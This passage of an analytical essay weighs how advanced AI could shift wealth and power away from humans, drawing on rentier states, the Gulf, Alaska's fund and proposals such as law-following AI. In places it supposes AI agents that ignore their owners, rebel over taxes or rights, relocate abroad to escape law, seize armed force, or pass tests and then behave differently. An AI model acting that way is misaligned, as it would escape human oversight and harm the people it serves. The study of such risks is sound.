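A round is roughly the time one generation of capital takes to replace another. If that takes ten years, 69 rounds last almost 700 years, but if it takes one year, they last about a human lifetime. Faster growth shortens the rounds because new technology makes old equipment obsolete sooner.

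This calculation applies the loss to everything humans own. A milder assumption is that humans keep what they have and AI agents capture only a fraction *f* of each year's gains on it. If everyone earns the same return and reinvests it all, human wealth grows at 1 − *f* times the rate of the whole economy. Once the economy has grown by a factor *G*, human wealth has grown by a factor of *G* to the power 1 − *f*, and the human share has fallen from 100 per cent to *G* to the power −*f*.

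| Fraction of gains that goes to AI agents | Human share after 100-fold growth | Growth in human wealth | Human share after million-fold growth | Growth in human wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 95-fold | 87% | 870,000-fold |
| 10% | 63% | 63-fold | 25% | 250,000-fold |
| 50% | 10% | 10-fold | 0.1% | 1,000-fold |

On this assumption, a leak of 1 per cent hardly matters, even after enormous growth. Millidge's conclusion therefore holds only if the leak is large or old capital keeps losing its value. He expects a large leak because he guesses that established owners receive less than half of the value created in an economy like today's. But the rest has always gone to human founders, workers and customers, so we can't infer from industrial history how much AI agents would capture.

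### AI agents would have to own and save

As long as AI agents can't own what they earn, humans hold 100 per cent of wealth, and a shareholder who fails to invest in the next great industry falls behind only other people. The human share starts to fall only when AI agents can hold assets, whether legally or in practice. Kulveit and colleagues think some AI systems may effectively come to own themselves.

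Millidge would prevent AI populations from copying themselves, trading and supporting themselves independently, whereas Salib, Goldstein and Assadi want AI agents to own property so that they have something to lose. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that AI agents will find it hard to do business without property rights, but will end up with all the capital if they have them, even if human titles remain valid. If he is right, the property rights that give agents a reason to respect human property also let their wealth outgrow it. Agents would at least have less to gain from seizing human property as the human share shrank.

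AI agents could gain a larger share of wealth by saving more than humans, even if they captured none of the returns on capital that humans own. Suppose agents own 1 per cent of all wealth and everyone earns 10 per cent a year. Humans spend 3 per cent of their wealth each year, while the agents reinvest everything. Human wealth then grows by 7 per cent a year and the agents' by 10 per cent, so the agents own as much as humans after about 166 years. By then, humans are about 75,000 times richer than when they started. If humans spent only 1 per cent a year, the agents would need about 500 years. If the agents spent the same share of their wealth as humans, each group's share of the total wouldn't change.

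The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026), suggested that selection would favour AI agents that save. Agents might well spend freely, for example by running calculations they valued for their own sake, which would be consumption just as buying a concert ticket is for a human. But whatever most agents wanted, those that accumulated the most, or the firms that used them, would come to hold most of the wealth. As a human example, Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits for him to spend, but prefers to let the company build more data centres.

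Trade could also move money from humans to the machine economy. Patel expects people to keep paying for human baristas and dancers, but only humans want a human to do such work. Humans will also spend some of their money on machine-made goods, while AI agents have no similar reason to buy from humans.

### If the capital stays in human hands

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Patel and the economist Philip Trammell make a very different forecast. They assume that property survives and that humans go on owning the machines, and they expect wealth to become concentrated among fewer and fewer people.

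Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to keep growing unless something like war or redistribution interrupts it. They agree with most economists that he was wrong about the past. As owners accumulate capital, each piece earns less and the workers who use it become more valuable, so wages rise. For example, two carpenters gain a lot from a second saw but very little from a tenth. Robots that could do all the work would remove this limit on inequality, because each new robot would be useful without a worker. Capital has received 20 to 40 per cent of income in developed countries, and Trammell and Patel expect its share to approach 100 per cent.

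Small differences in saving and returns would then lead to large differences in wealth. If two equal fortunes grow at 8 and 6 per cent a year, the first will be about six and a half times as large as the second after a century. Rich people have tended to save more, and they can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent by the time Trammell and Patel wrote.

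The winners would also need to take the right amount of risk, which a formula called the Kelly rule specifies. If a bet doubles the stake six times in ten and loses it otherwise, the right stake under the rule is 20 per cent of the bettor's fortune each time. In the long run, a bettor who follows the rule can expect his fortune to grow by about 2 per cent a bet, while one who stakes half each time can expect his to shrink by about 3 per cent a bet, even though the odds are good.

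Trammell and Patel conclude that, without redistribution, almost everything will eventually belong to the most patient investors among those who were richest at the transition, or among their heirs. Poor countries would largely stop catching up with rich ones because they could no longer attract investment by offering underused labour.

Like Trammell and Patel, Millidge thinks small investors will miss the fastest growth. But he expects the gains to go to independent AI agents, while they expect them to go to rich humans. The forecasts differ mainly because Trammell and Patel treat AI entrepreneurs as capital that people own and leave to their heirs.

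Rudolf Laine, who writes about AI, also expects capital to matter more once machines can replace human labour, because money will buy results more reliably. Money often can't do this now, since talented people are rare and hard for outsiders to identify, and many care more about their own projects than about pay. Jeff Bezos's space company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had better funding for most of its history, but SpaceX has achieved far more. An AI that can do research could be copied for anyone with enough computers, and would work on whatever the buyer wanted. Laine therefore expects people who start with little money to lose their main route to wealth and power, which is being unusually good at something.

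Laine and Millidge disagree about how much control owners of capital would have. If AI workers reliably do what they are told, a rich person can direct a large organisation without depending on independent-minded managers, and capital buys more power than ever. If AI workers pursue their own aims, owners have the same problem as today's shareholders, but with managers who are much harder to supervise.

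### What the critics dispute

The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) that capital's share of income can rise a long way without reaching 100 per cent. Investors stop adding machines when the next one would earn too little to cover its loss of value and give them the return they want. If AI equipment loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return, the next machine must earn at least 33 per cent a year, no matter how many there are already. If returns fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital receiving 70 or 80 per cent of income and workers the rest.

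Albrecht also criticises Trammell and Patel's remedy, a progressive global tax on capital. While labour still matters, he argues, such a tax would discourage saving, so firms would have fewer machines and workers would earn less. His objections suggest that workers could keep an income for longer than Trammell and Patel expect, but they give less reason to think that small owners would keep any influence.

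Other critics doubt that humans would remain the owners. Kulveit, commenting on the essay, cited Millidge and predicted that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Trammell and Patel consider charitable trusts as future holders of capital but not AI systems. This is a serious gap in their argument. If the most patient investors end up owning nearly everything, those investors need not be human, since an AI agent doesn't age and could be very patient.

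Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, asks whether owning the robots would matter if they could meet everyone's material needs. He also thinks people will keep creating work for one another because they want things from other humans. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, told Patel about an experiment that gives some evidence for that preference. People offered much more for a unique art print if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, offers for the human-made print fell sharply, while offers for the AI print didn't change.

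In the same interview, Trammell argued that spending on human services may stay small. In Trammell's example, a Mongolian economist of the distant past might have predicted that people with enough yogurt, yurts and horses would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Human services could therefore give many people an income, but only a small share of a rapidly growing economy.

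### Who owns the shares now

If these arguments are right, only a minority of humans will live on rents. Trammell and Patel give 2023 figures for who owned publicly traded shares in the United States.

| American households, ranked by wealth | Share of all household stockholdings | Average holding, if the national average is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 5,400 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 433 |
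| Next 40% | 6% | 15 |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 2 |

In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares, and about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population. A cheap house gives its owner somewhere to live but doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy.

Wealth looks more equally distributed if it includes state pensions. According to City Journal, Social Security then accounts for about half the wealth of the bottom 90 per cent of Americans. But these pensions depend mainly on taxes on wages, and Congress can change them. They give recipients no vote in any company and no claim on the profits of AI.

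Even a modest holding of shares might be enough to live on. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, the blogger Scott Alexander calculates that 25,000 dollars in the stock market would become 2.5 million if the economy grew 100-fold. To keep people without savings as well off as they are now, governments and charities would need to redistribute only about 1 per cent of wealth. In the United States they already redistribute about 27 per cent of income.

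Alexander's calculation assumes that shares keep pace with the economy, which Millidge doubts. If AI agents captured half the gains, the 25,000 dollars would grow to 250,000. The owner would also have to keep the shares until they grew. Someone who lost a job early and had no other income might spend all 25,000 dollars within a year, and Alexander warns that workers in the first industries affected could have a very bad time.

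Some people might also catch up later. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to Laine, Alexander imagines a basic income of 50,000 dollars a year and investments that grow 1,000-fold in the first year. A person who saved half the payment would have 25 million dollars a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all would have only the next payment. Returns that high seem implausible, but the example shows how inequality could come from sources other than old fortunes. It also assumes that somebody keeps paying the basic income.

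### Wealth, living standards and control

A falling share of wealth, a falling standard of living and a loss of control can each happen without the others, though people often confuse the first with the other two.

| Situation | Human share of wealth | Human living standards | Who controls the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy grows 100-fold and AI agents capture half the gains | 10% | Higher on average | Depends on laws and voting rights |
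| A few people own all the obedient machines and share nothing | 100% | Very high for owners; disastrous for people who need wages | The owners |
| Humans hold every share, but AI managers ignore them | 100% | Could be high | The managers |
| AI agents bid up the price of land and energy faster than human incomes rise | Small | Lower | Mostly AI agents |

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, humans stay wealthy but direct less and less of the economy, until nearly all economic activity serves purposes that mean nothing to them. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Suppose a household's income rises from 100 to 1,000, but the cost of its food, housing and power rises from 60 to 1,200. The household is worse off because it can no longer afford all the essentials it used to buy.

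People also disagree about how much a purely relative loss would matter. *Dos Capital* defends a future in which some people own galaxies, as long as everyone else lives safely and very well. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* rejects a similar future, in which fortunes made before advanced AI become permanent property rights in space and the underclass is rich only by 2026 standards. Mowshowitz accepts that extreme wealth can turn into political power. If it did, everyone else would depend on the galaxy owners to leave them alone.

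Humans can have control without owning most of the wealth. If they own 10 per cent of a company and their shares carry ten votes each, while all other shares carry one, they have about 53 per cent of the votes. A government can also regulate companies in which it owns nothing. But these powers depend on managers and officials carrying out decisions, and on humans being able to tell whether they have done so.

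Ownership could therefore keep a few people among the powerful, if they held controlling stakes in companies whose AI systems obeyed them. Their consent would matter to the rest of the coalition because they could direct much of its production and force. The owner of an index fund would have no such power and could not ensure that the dividends continued. Most Americans own too few shares to live on dividends, so if they lost their wages they would need government support.

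## Do states that live on rents look after citizens they do not need?

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing people's work. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil, which a small workforce can produce. Oil sells for far more than it costs to pump, so most of the price is rent. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state. If a government drew its income from AI in much the same way, people who owned no capital and could not earn a wage would depend on that government.

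*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that a government living on rents would have little reason to look after citizens it does not need. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine think states care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. Suppose a state spends 200,000 dollars on a child's schooling and health care, and the child grows up to pay 500,000 dollars in taxes. If AI does all the work, the child will pay almost nothing, and the state will earn more by spending the money on power stations for data centres. Parents may still want a human teacher, but the state would not earn back the cost of one.

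Drago and Laine named this the intelligence curse after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly and govern badly. They expect AI's version to be stronger. Oil will eventually run out, so rulers of oil states have some reason to train people for other industries, and they still need human soldiers and officials. AI would keep improving and could do those jobs too. Governments would also compete, so a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind one that didn't.

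The argument is weaker where it treats the state as an investor. Rich democracies already spend heavily on people who will never pay the money back, and voters want them to. Public pensions alone take about 8 per cent of national income in the average country of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich. Drago and Laine accept that votes matter. Much therefore depends on whether voters can keep control of a state that no longer needs their work.

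### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured each country's reliance on oil as its fuel exports divided by its national income, which was 48 per cent for Brunei and 13 per cent for Norway. Countries that relied more on oil were less democratic, even outside the Middle East and after he allowed for other influences such as Islam. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of crops did not. This fits the idea of a rentier state, because mines employ few people and governments can easily take their profits, while farm income goes to many private growers.

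Ross tested several explanations. A government with oil money can tax people lightly and hand out favours, which gives them less reason to demand a say. It can also afford a larger security force. Oil can also make a country rich without the social changes that usually come with wealth and help to produce democracy. AI revenue could have all these effects. But the link between taxes and democracy is disputed. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

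Bad government might also cause reliance on oil, rather than the reverse. If a dictator ruins his country's farms and factories, oil will make up most of what is left. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by following each country over time, with data going back to 1800. In 8 of the 53 oil- or mineral-reliant countries they examined, democracy tended to decline as resource income rose. In 19 the two rose together, and in 26 there was no clear pattern. Their statistical tests on a larger group of countries found no resource curse either.

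Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the curse began only around 1980. In 1949 four countries produced more than 100 dollars' worth of oil per person, compared with 49 in 2006, so data from most of the two centuries could show little about oil's effects. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. One study that Andersen and Ross cite found that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

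Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil did so more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least 500 dollars of oil income per person as producers, the gap was fivefold. They also point out that Haber and Menaldo's study of 53 countries had no comparison group. Oil producers did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries changed much more, so the producers may have democratized faster without oil.

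Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument here, but the effect they find is modest. By their estimates, an extra 2,600 dollars of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 to 5 points out of 100 over five years, depending on when they assume the effect began. They admit that they can't prove nationalisation caused the change. Latin America seems to be an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic than their neighbours. He attributes this to oil letting governments spend without taxing the rich, who then have less to fear from elections.

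If oil became a curse only when governments captured the profits, it matters who receives the profits from AI. A government that owned the AI systems could resemble the oil states after 1980. But the companies might keep the money. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for taxing AI use in *Position*, and warn that AI companies could shift their profits to countries with low taxes, as other multinational technology companies do. The government would then have neither wages nor AI profits to tax, and couldn't support its people even if it wanted to.

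The research is more encouraging for people who already live in democracies. Andersen and Ross cite studies finding that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no effect, on average, on existing democracies. Ross's later review of the field, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, also concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. But few democracies have lived mainly on rents, so there is little evidence about what would happen if most did.

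### Why Oman built clinics and Equatorial Guinea did not

A dictatorship can also look after its people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same ruler for decades. In Oman, the number of children who died young fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

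Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. They agree with Drago and Laine that rulers with oil will normally keep the money for themselves and a few allies. But in the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's sultans faced a left-wing rebellion, backed by neighbouring South Yemen, that aimed to overthrow the monarchy. The government built schools and clinics to draw people away from the rebellion, and oil revenue let it pay for these and for soldiers at the same time.

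Eibl and Hertog tested the idea on other countries by comparing those that faced an organised threat with similar ones that didn't. In oil-rich countries, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the 15 years after such a threat began, and access to health care and education became more equal. They found no such benefit in countries without oil. Separatist movements didn't lead to better services either, since people who want their own state are hard to win over this way. A government may also withdraw services to punish them.

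The Arab uprisings of 2011 showed that rulers can respond to unrest with spending or force. Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending, including half a million homes and 60,000 security jobs. In Bahrain, where much of the population was already protesting, the government crushed the movement with the help of Saudi and Emirati forces. Many of Bahrain's police were foreign recruits who had no relatives among the protesters.

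Drago and Laine give three reasons not to count on fear of revolt to protect people. Rulers who give way under threat still have an incentive to neglect people, they can return to repression later, and AI could help them spot opponents early and defeat an uprising with drones. The third reason is the strongest because, as in the earlier model of revolt, people gain very little from a threat that is almost certain to fail.

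Their second objection is more doubtful, because Eibl and Hertog find that welfare programmes tend to last. Cuts give a government's opponents a cause that everyone affected can rally around. But rulers can reduce benefits gradually. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (Gengler, Shockley and Ewers, 2019) describes how the Gulf monarchies began to add taxes and cut subsidies that had supported citizens for generations. Saudi Arabia introduced a 5 per cent sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, when oil prices collapsed. It also ended a monthly allowance for public employees, and there was no serious unrest.

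Small payments may not even keep the peace. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that sharing a large portion of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while sharing a small portion can trigger it. They also find that direct payments to people prevent conflict better than payments to local governments. These findings give a ruler who fears violence a reason to be generous, but not toward people who can't fight.

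### Norway still needs its workers

Norway is the usual example of a country that shared its oil wealth well. Its government invests the money in a fund that was worth over 1.7 trillion dollars in 2025, or more than 300,000 dollars for each Norwegian. Parliament follows a rule that the government may normally spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year, or roughly 9,000 dollars a person. Most of this pays for public services, so people receive little of it as cash.

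Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, more than sixty years before its first big oil discovery. It had honest officials, working courts and a press that watched the government closely. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that countries without this history could easily copy Norway, and conclude that people need strong democratic institutions before AI revenue arrives.

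That seems right, but Norway can't show that such institutions would be enough. Drago and Laine list it among the states that get most of their income from resources, but by their own figures oil provides only about 30 per cent of its revenue. The rest comes largely from people who work and spend. A Norwegian government that neglected its schools would lose money as well as votes, so it has never faced the full temptation that Drago and Laine describe.

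Timor-Leste, a small country in Southeast Asia, is a closer test. It became independent in 2002, and withdrawals from its petroleum fund have paid for most of its budget. Governments there have left office after losing competitive elections. Many Timorese are still very poor, and the fund could run out within a generation. This suggests that a democracy can survive on rents for two decades, though Timor-Leste's government has always relied on human soldiers and officials.

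### In the Gulf, the excluded people do the work

Citizens are a minority in several Gulf monarchies. They make up about an eighth of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, about a third in Kuwait and a little under half in Bahrain. In Saudi Arabia and Oman they are a small majority. Almost everyone else is a migrant worker or a worker's relative, mostly from South Asia, other Arab countries or Africa.

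Around four in five employed citizens in Kuwait and Qatar work for the state or a company it owns. In Saudi Arabia the share was about two-thirds in the mid-2010s, but it has since fallen as private companies hired more Saudis. These states could run their offices with fewer people, so many of the jobs are partly a way to share out oil money. Migrants build the roads, clean the houses and staff most private businesses.

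| | Citizens | Migrant workers |
|---|---|---|
| Right to stay | Permanent, unless the state withdraws citizenship | Lasts as long as a work permit, which usually ties the worker to an employer |
| Work | Preference for government posts | Lower pay; some need the employer's consent to change jobs |
| Public support | Free schools and health care, often with help to buy a home | Limited; many rely on what the employer provides |
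| Political rights | Elections in some states, but no power to remove the ruling family | No vote in national elections, and few legal ways to organise or strike |

The rules differ between countries and have loosened in some. Qatar, for example, stopped requiring most migrants to get an employer's permission to leave the country or change jobs, and in 2021 it introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals (about 275 dollars) a month, plus food and housing. Still, a migrant who loses a job may soon have to leave, and very few migrants can ever become citizens. In Norway, by comparison, foreign residents can usually vote in local elections after three years and join the national insurance scheme.

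The state needs migrants' labour but gives them few rights, while it provides jobs, homes and health care to citizens whose work it could often do without. This is close to the opposite of what the intelligence curse predicts. Migrants gain little from being useful because employers can replace them and the police can deport anyone who organises a strike. Citizens benefit because the rulers draw their soldiers, officials and supporters from among them, and many citizens are related to someone with influence.

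Qatar could therefore be a model for people who hope to live comfortably on AI's work, with AI agents in place of the migrants. But migrants in the Gulf have no weapons, and citizens hold the senior posts in the army and the ministries. If autonomous AI agents controlled most of the armed force, humans would resemble Qatari citizens in a country where the migrants also ran the army, the police and the treasury. Following Qatar's model would also deny AI agents any rights, and Salib, Goldstein and Assadi think this would give them a reason to rebel.

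If the machines obeyed a small group of human owners, the Gulf states would be a better guide. Most people might live well but have no way to remove the owners, who would also decide who belonged. Since 2024 Kuwait's government has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had gained it by marrying Kuwaitis. The emir suspended the elected parliament the same year, so they had no representatives in it who could object.

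### Are most Saudis and Omanis poor?

Irwin and colleagues argue that such states neglect their citizens, and write that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". If that were true, it would be a strong reason not to rely on a state that lives on rents.

Income figures don't support the claim for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income economies. In the early 2020s, average national income was roughly 30,000 dollars a person in Saudi Arabia and 20,000 in Oman. Most people could still be poor, because these averages include oil money that never reaches households. But they also include millions of low-paid migrants, who lower the averages.

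Wages are a better check. Since 2021 a Saudi company has had to pay a citizen at least 4,000 riyals a month, about 1,070 dollars, for that person to count fully towards its quota of Saudi staff. A family of six living on one such wage would have nearly 6 dollars a day each, which is tight but about twice the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. Citizens with government jobs usually earn more. Around 10 million Saudis, roughly half of all citizens, also belong to households that receive cash from a programme set up in 2017. Oman's fall in child deaths would also be hard to explain if most families there were destitute.

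Some Saudis are very poor. Philip Alston, then the United Nations' expert on extreme poverty, visited in 2017 and described conditions in parts of the southwest that he thought would shock other Saudis. In Venezuela, surveys by local universities found that most households had fallen into extreme poverty by the end of the 2010s, as oil income collapsed after years of mismanagement. Venezuelans who depended on oil-funded benefits suffered because the state could no longer pay for them, which is a different danger from a rich state seeing no reason to pay.

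The Gulf is therefore a better example of people living well with little power over those who pay them than of a state letting people starve because it doesn't need them.

### Would AI agents support humans as workers support pensioners?

Patel compares the future relationship between AI agents and humans to that between workers and retired people. He estimates that an American who earns at least 100,000 dollars a year pays about 20 per cent of it to the old. Few workers would freely give that much to a 70-year-old stranger, but they pay because refusing would mean breaking the law or leaving the country. Patel thinks AI agents would pay for humans in the same way, as long as the tax was bearable and they could work freely. If the tax rose to 99 per cent, they might leave or rebel.

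The comparison between humans and pensioners has some force, because rich countries have supported pensioners for generations without needing their work or relying on workers' affection for them. Supporting humans could be a lighter burden for AI agents, since it might take only a small share of a much larger economy.

Workers who pay for pensions have reasons to keep doing so that AI agents might not share. Old people vote in large numbers, so a politician who cuts pensions risks losing office. In the American election of 2020, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 or over voted, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24. Human votes would restrain AI agents only if the agents accepted the result, and if agents could vote too, they might soon outnumber humans by copying themselves.

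When a government cuts pensions, many workers have to help their own parents, so the cut saves them less than it seems to. An AI agent has no parents to support, so it would lose nothing itself if a human pensioner became poor.

Most workers also expect to grow old. Suppose each generation pays 20 towards pensions and later receives 30 because the economy has grown. Workers who stopped paying would save 20, but their children might do the same, and the workers would then lose the 30. An AI agent that could never draw a pension would save 20 by stopping and lose nothing.

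Assadi's argument about obsolescence only partly fills this gap, because it gives agents a reason to respect humans' savings but much less reason to fund payments to humans who have none. An agent could provide for its own retirement by investing, or by supporting a pension scheme that covered obsolete agents but not humans.

Even with all these advantages, pensioners don't have a secure legal claim to their pensions. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid into the American pension system for 19 years. The government deported him in 1956 because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his pension under a law Congress had passed after he joined the scheme. The Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension in 1960, ruling that workers have no property right to their future benefits. That law affected few American pensioners, but Greece cut pensions much more widely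 after its debt crisis began in 2010, even though its pensioners had votes and many were supporting their unemployed children.

An AI agent could also leave a country more easily than most workers, whose homes, relatives and language tie them to it. The agent could be running on computers abroad within hours if someone there had room for it. Patel replies that humans will start with nearly all the factories, computers and power stations, so agents that stay within human law will grow faster than agents that try to build an economy elsewhere. That reason to stay weakens as agents acquire such assets themselves, or as other countries compete to attract them by lowering taxes.

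If the machines obey human owners, those owners will be the taxpayers. The comparison with pensions fits them better than it fits AI agents, because they have parents and children and can lose elections. But someone who owns a fleet of robots can support his whole family without a public pension and doesn't have to fear poverty in old age. He would have much the same reason as an AI agent to want the payments to stop, and only other people's votes would make him keep paying.

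## Which arrangements would make human claims hard to revoke?

India's princes lost an income that the constitution had guaranteed, so writing a promise into law is not enough on its own. Whether the promise lasts also depends on who would enforce it once humans had little power to do so themselves, and on who besides the recipients would lose if someone broke it. The main proposals differ considerably on both points.

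### One law of property

Grace and Assadi would have AI agents hold property under the same law as humans, so that the agents would defend human titles to protect their own. Some American states are moving the other way. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or passed laws denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho passed such a law, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and then Utah, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025) describes an Ohio bill that would bar AI systems from owning property or leading a business.

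Supporters of these laws also want to protect humans. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* finds that legislators in Idaho and Utah seem to have believed that granting personhood to nonhumans would dilute human rights. One Idaho representative said she didn't want children to be "inferior to artificial intelligences".

The main weakness of a shared law is that lawmakers can add an exception, as Henry VIII's parliament did for monasteries. Mixed ownership would make an exception more disruptive. If humans and AI agents held units in the same thousand investment funds, taking only the human share would require breaking up all thousand. This would inconvenience the agents, but a determined majority could still do it.

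### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Suppose a president tells the AI agents that run a benefits office to delete the claims of everyone in a region that voted against him. Some human officials would refuse, but an agent that always obeyed its superiors would not. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders and don't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on the agents without making them legal persons. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds a parallel for this status in Spanish law.

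O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that lawsuits after the fact would restrain governments, which are often immune from them. They would rather have agents tested before a government may use them. The state could also make contracts voidable if a lawless agent obtained them by deceit, or require chips that run only certified agents. These are still proposals, although AI companies already instruct their agents to obey the law.

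This safeguard could work even if humans had no force, because the machines would refuse to break the law. It would have helped the Cherokees, since law-following surveyors would have stopped dividing up their land after the Supreme Court ruled against Georgia. But it would not have protected the princes, because a law-following treasury would have stopped their payments on the day the constitutional amendment took effect.

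Anyone who wanted to rob people through law-following agents would therefore have to change the law first, which takes time and gives opponents a chance to object. It might be easier to change how the agents interpret the law. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having agents predict what a court would decide, and they worry that a single district judge could then alter the behaviour of every agent at once. In the United States, a president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and it is unclear whether agents could refuse to follow them.

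Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system reliably do what its developer intends, let alone obey the law. An agent might also pass its tests and then behave differently in office. The proposal is stronger as an extra barrier against human rulers who misuse obedient AI systems than as a barrier against agents with goals of their own.

### Who may order the machines to fight?

Human command of armed force would help the majority only if no small group held all of it. Suppose each of nine commanders has a 20 per cent chance of supporting an illegal order. The order has the same chance of going through if one of them controls the machines alone, but only about a 2 per cent chance if five of the nine must agree and they decide independently. The protection disappears if the same person appoints all nine.

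Existing rules are much looser. A 2023 US Defense Department directive asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but didn't require a person to approve each attack. Many states have endorsed a declaration that military AI must comply with the law of war. But *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that this law governs how states use weapons more than how engineers design them. The law also applies to armed conflict, so it gives little protection to people whose government sends machines to break up a strike.

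A country could require several institutions to approve any use of military machines against its own residents, while letting the machines fight abroad within limits that commanders set in advance. Generals may object that an army that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. That is a serious problem in a war between machines, but a poor reason to let machines act without approval at home, where a government rarely needs to use force within seconds.

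Enforcement would depend on the machines refusing orders that lacked the right approvals. People in every institution that shared command would lose if a rival took over the system, so they would have a reason to inspect it. But once someone had taken it over, the others would have no force left to take it back.

### Votes and decisions kept for people

No country lets AI agents vote, and some governments have begun to reserve other roles for humans. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, describes laws he signed on 30 September. Employers may no longer rely on AI alone to discipline or dismiss someone, lawyers may not hand core legal work entirely to AI, and comments at local government meetings must come from real people.

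A person in a job reserved for humans may do little more than sign what the machine recommends. A manager who must review 300 proposed dismissals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. A rule requiring human review still gives a dismissed worker grounds to challenge the decision in court if nobody looked at the case. But the employer saves money by breaking the rule and only the worker loses, so its value depends on courts that take workers' complaints seriously.

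Reserving votes for humans matters more, because voters can replace the people who write all the other rules. It also partly conflicts with Grace's advice not to give humans and AI agents different laws. The two can be partly reconciled, since many countries let foreigners own houses and companies but not vote in national elections. But foreign residents are usually a minority with another country to protect them. AI agents that produced nearly everything and paid nearly all the taxes would have a much stronger grievance about having no vote, and if they also controlled the army, they could act on it.

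### A public fund and the people who want its money

A public fund could give everyone a share of AI profits, whether or not they earn a wage. Alaska has run a similar fund with oil revenue for decades, and its dividend has proved less secure than the fund itself.

Oil companies paid Alaska 900 million dollars for drilling rights in 1969, and the state spent the money within a few years. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a permanent fund, whose principal the legislature can invest but not spend. The amendment didn't guarantee a dividend. An ordinary law created one later, and residents received their first payment, of 1,000 dollars each, in 1982.

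The dividend became popular. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to balance its budget, and 83 per cent said no. Oil prices later collapsed, and Alaska, which has no income tax or sales tax at the state level, had a deficit of more than 3 billion dollars. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for dividends, so each resident got 1,022 dollars instead of roughly 2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them the next year because the legislature had to approve the payment annually, like other spending. Voters then elected a governor who promised the full dividend, but the legislature didn't return to the old formula. The 2025 dividend was 1,000 dollars, although the fund had grown to more than 80 billion.

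Alaskans lost much of their Permanent Fund dividend even though they could vote. Cutting the dividend hurt only the recipients, while people who used state services or would otherwise have paid an income tax gained. Politicians left the fund's principal alone because spending it would have required voters to approve a constitutional amendment.

Suppose a country of 10 million people requires its AI companies to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owns a fifth of their stock. The stake is worth 1 trillion dollars and pays out 4 per cent a year, or 4,000 dollars a person. The constitution protects both the shares and the dividend. Thirty years later, hardly anyone pays tax on wages, machines guard the streets, and the companies' other owners, who might be AI agents or a few rich humans, want the money. They have several ways to get it, and the table applies each one to the original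 4,000-dollar payment.

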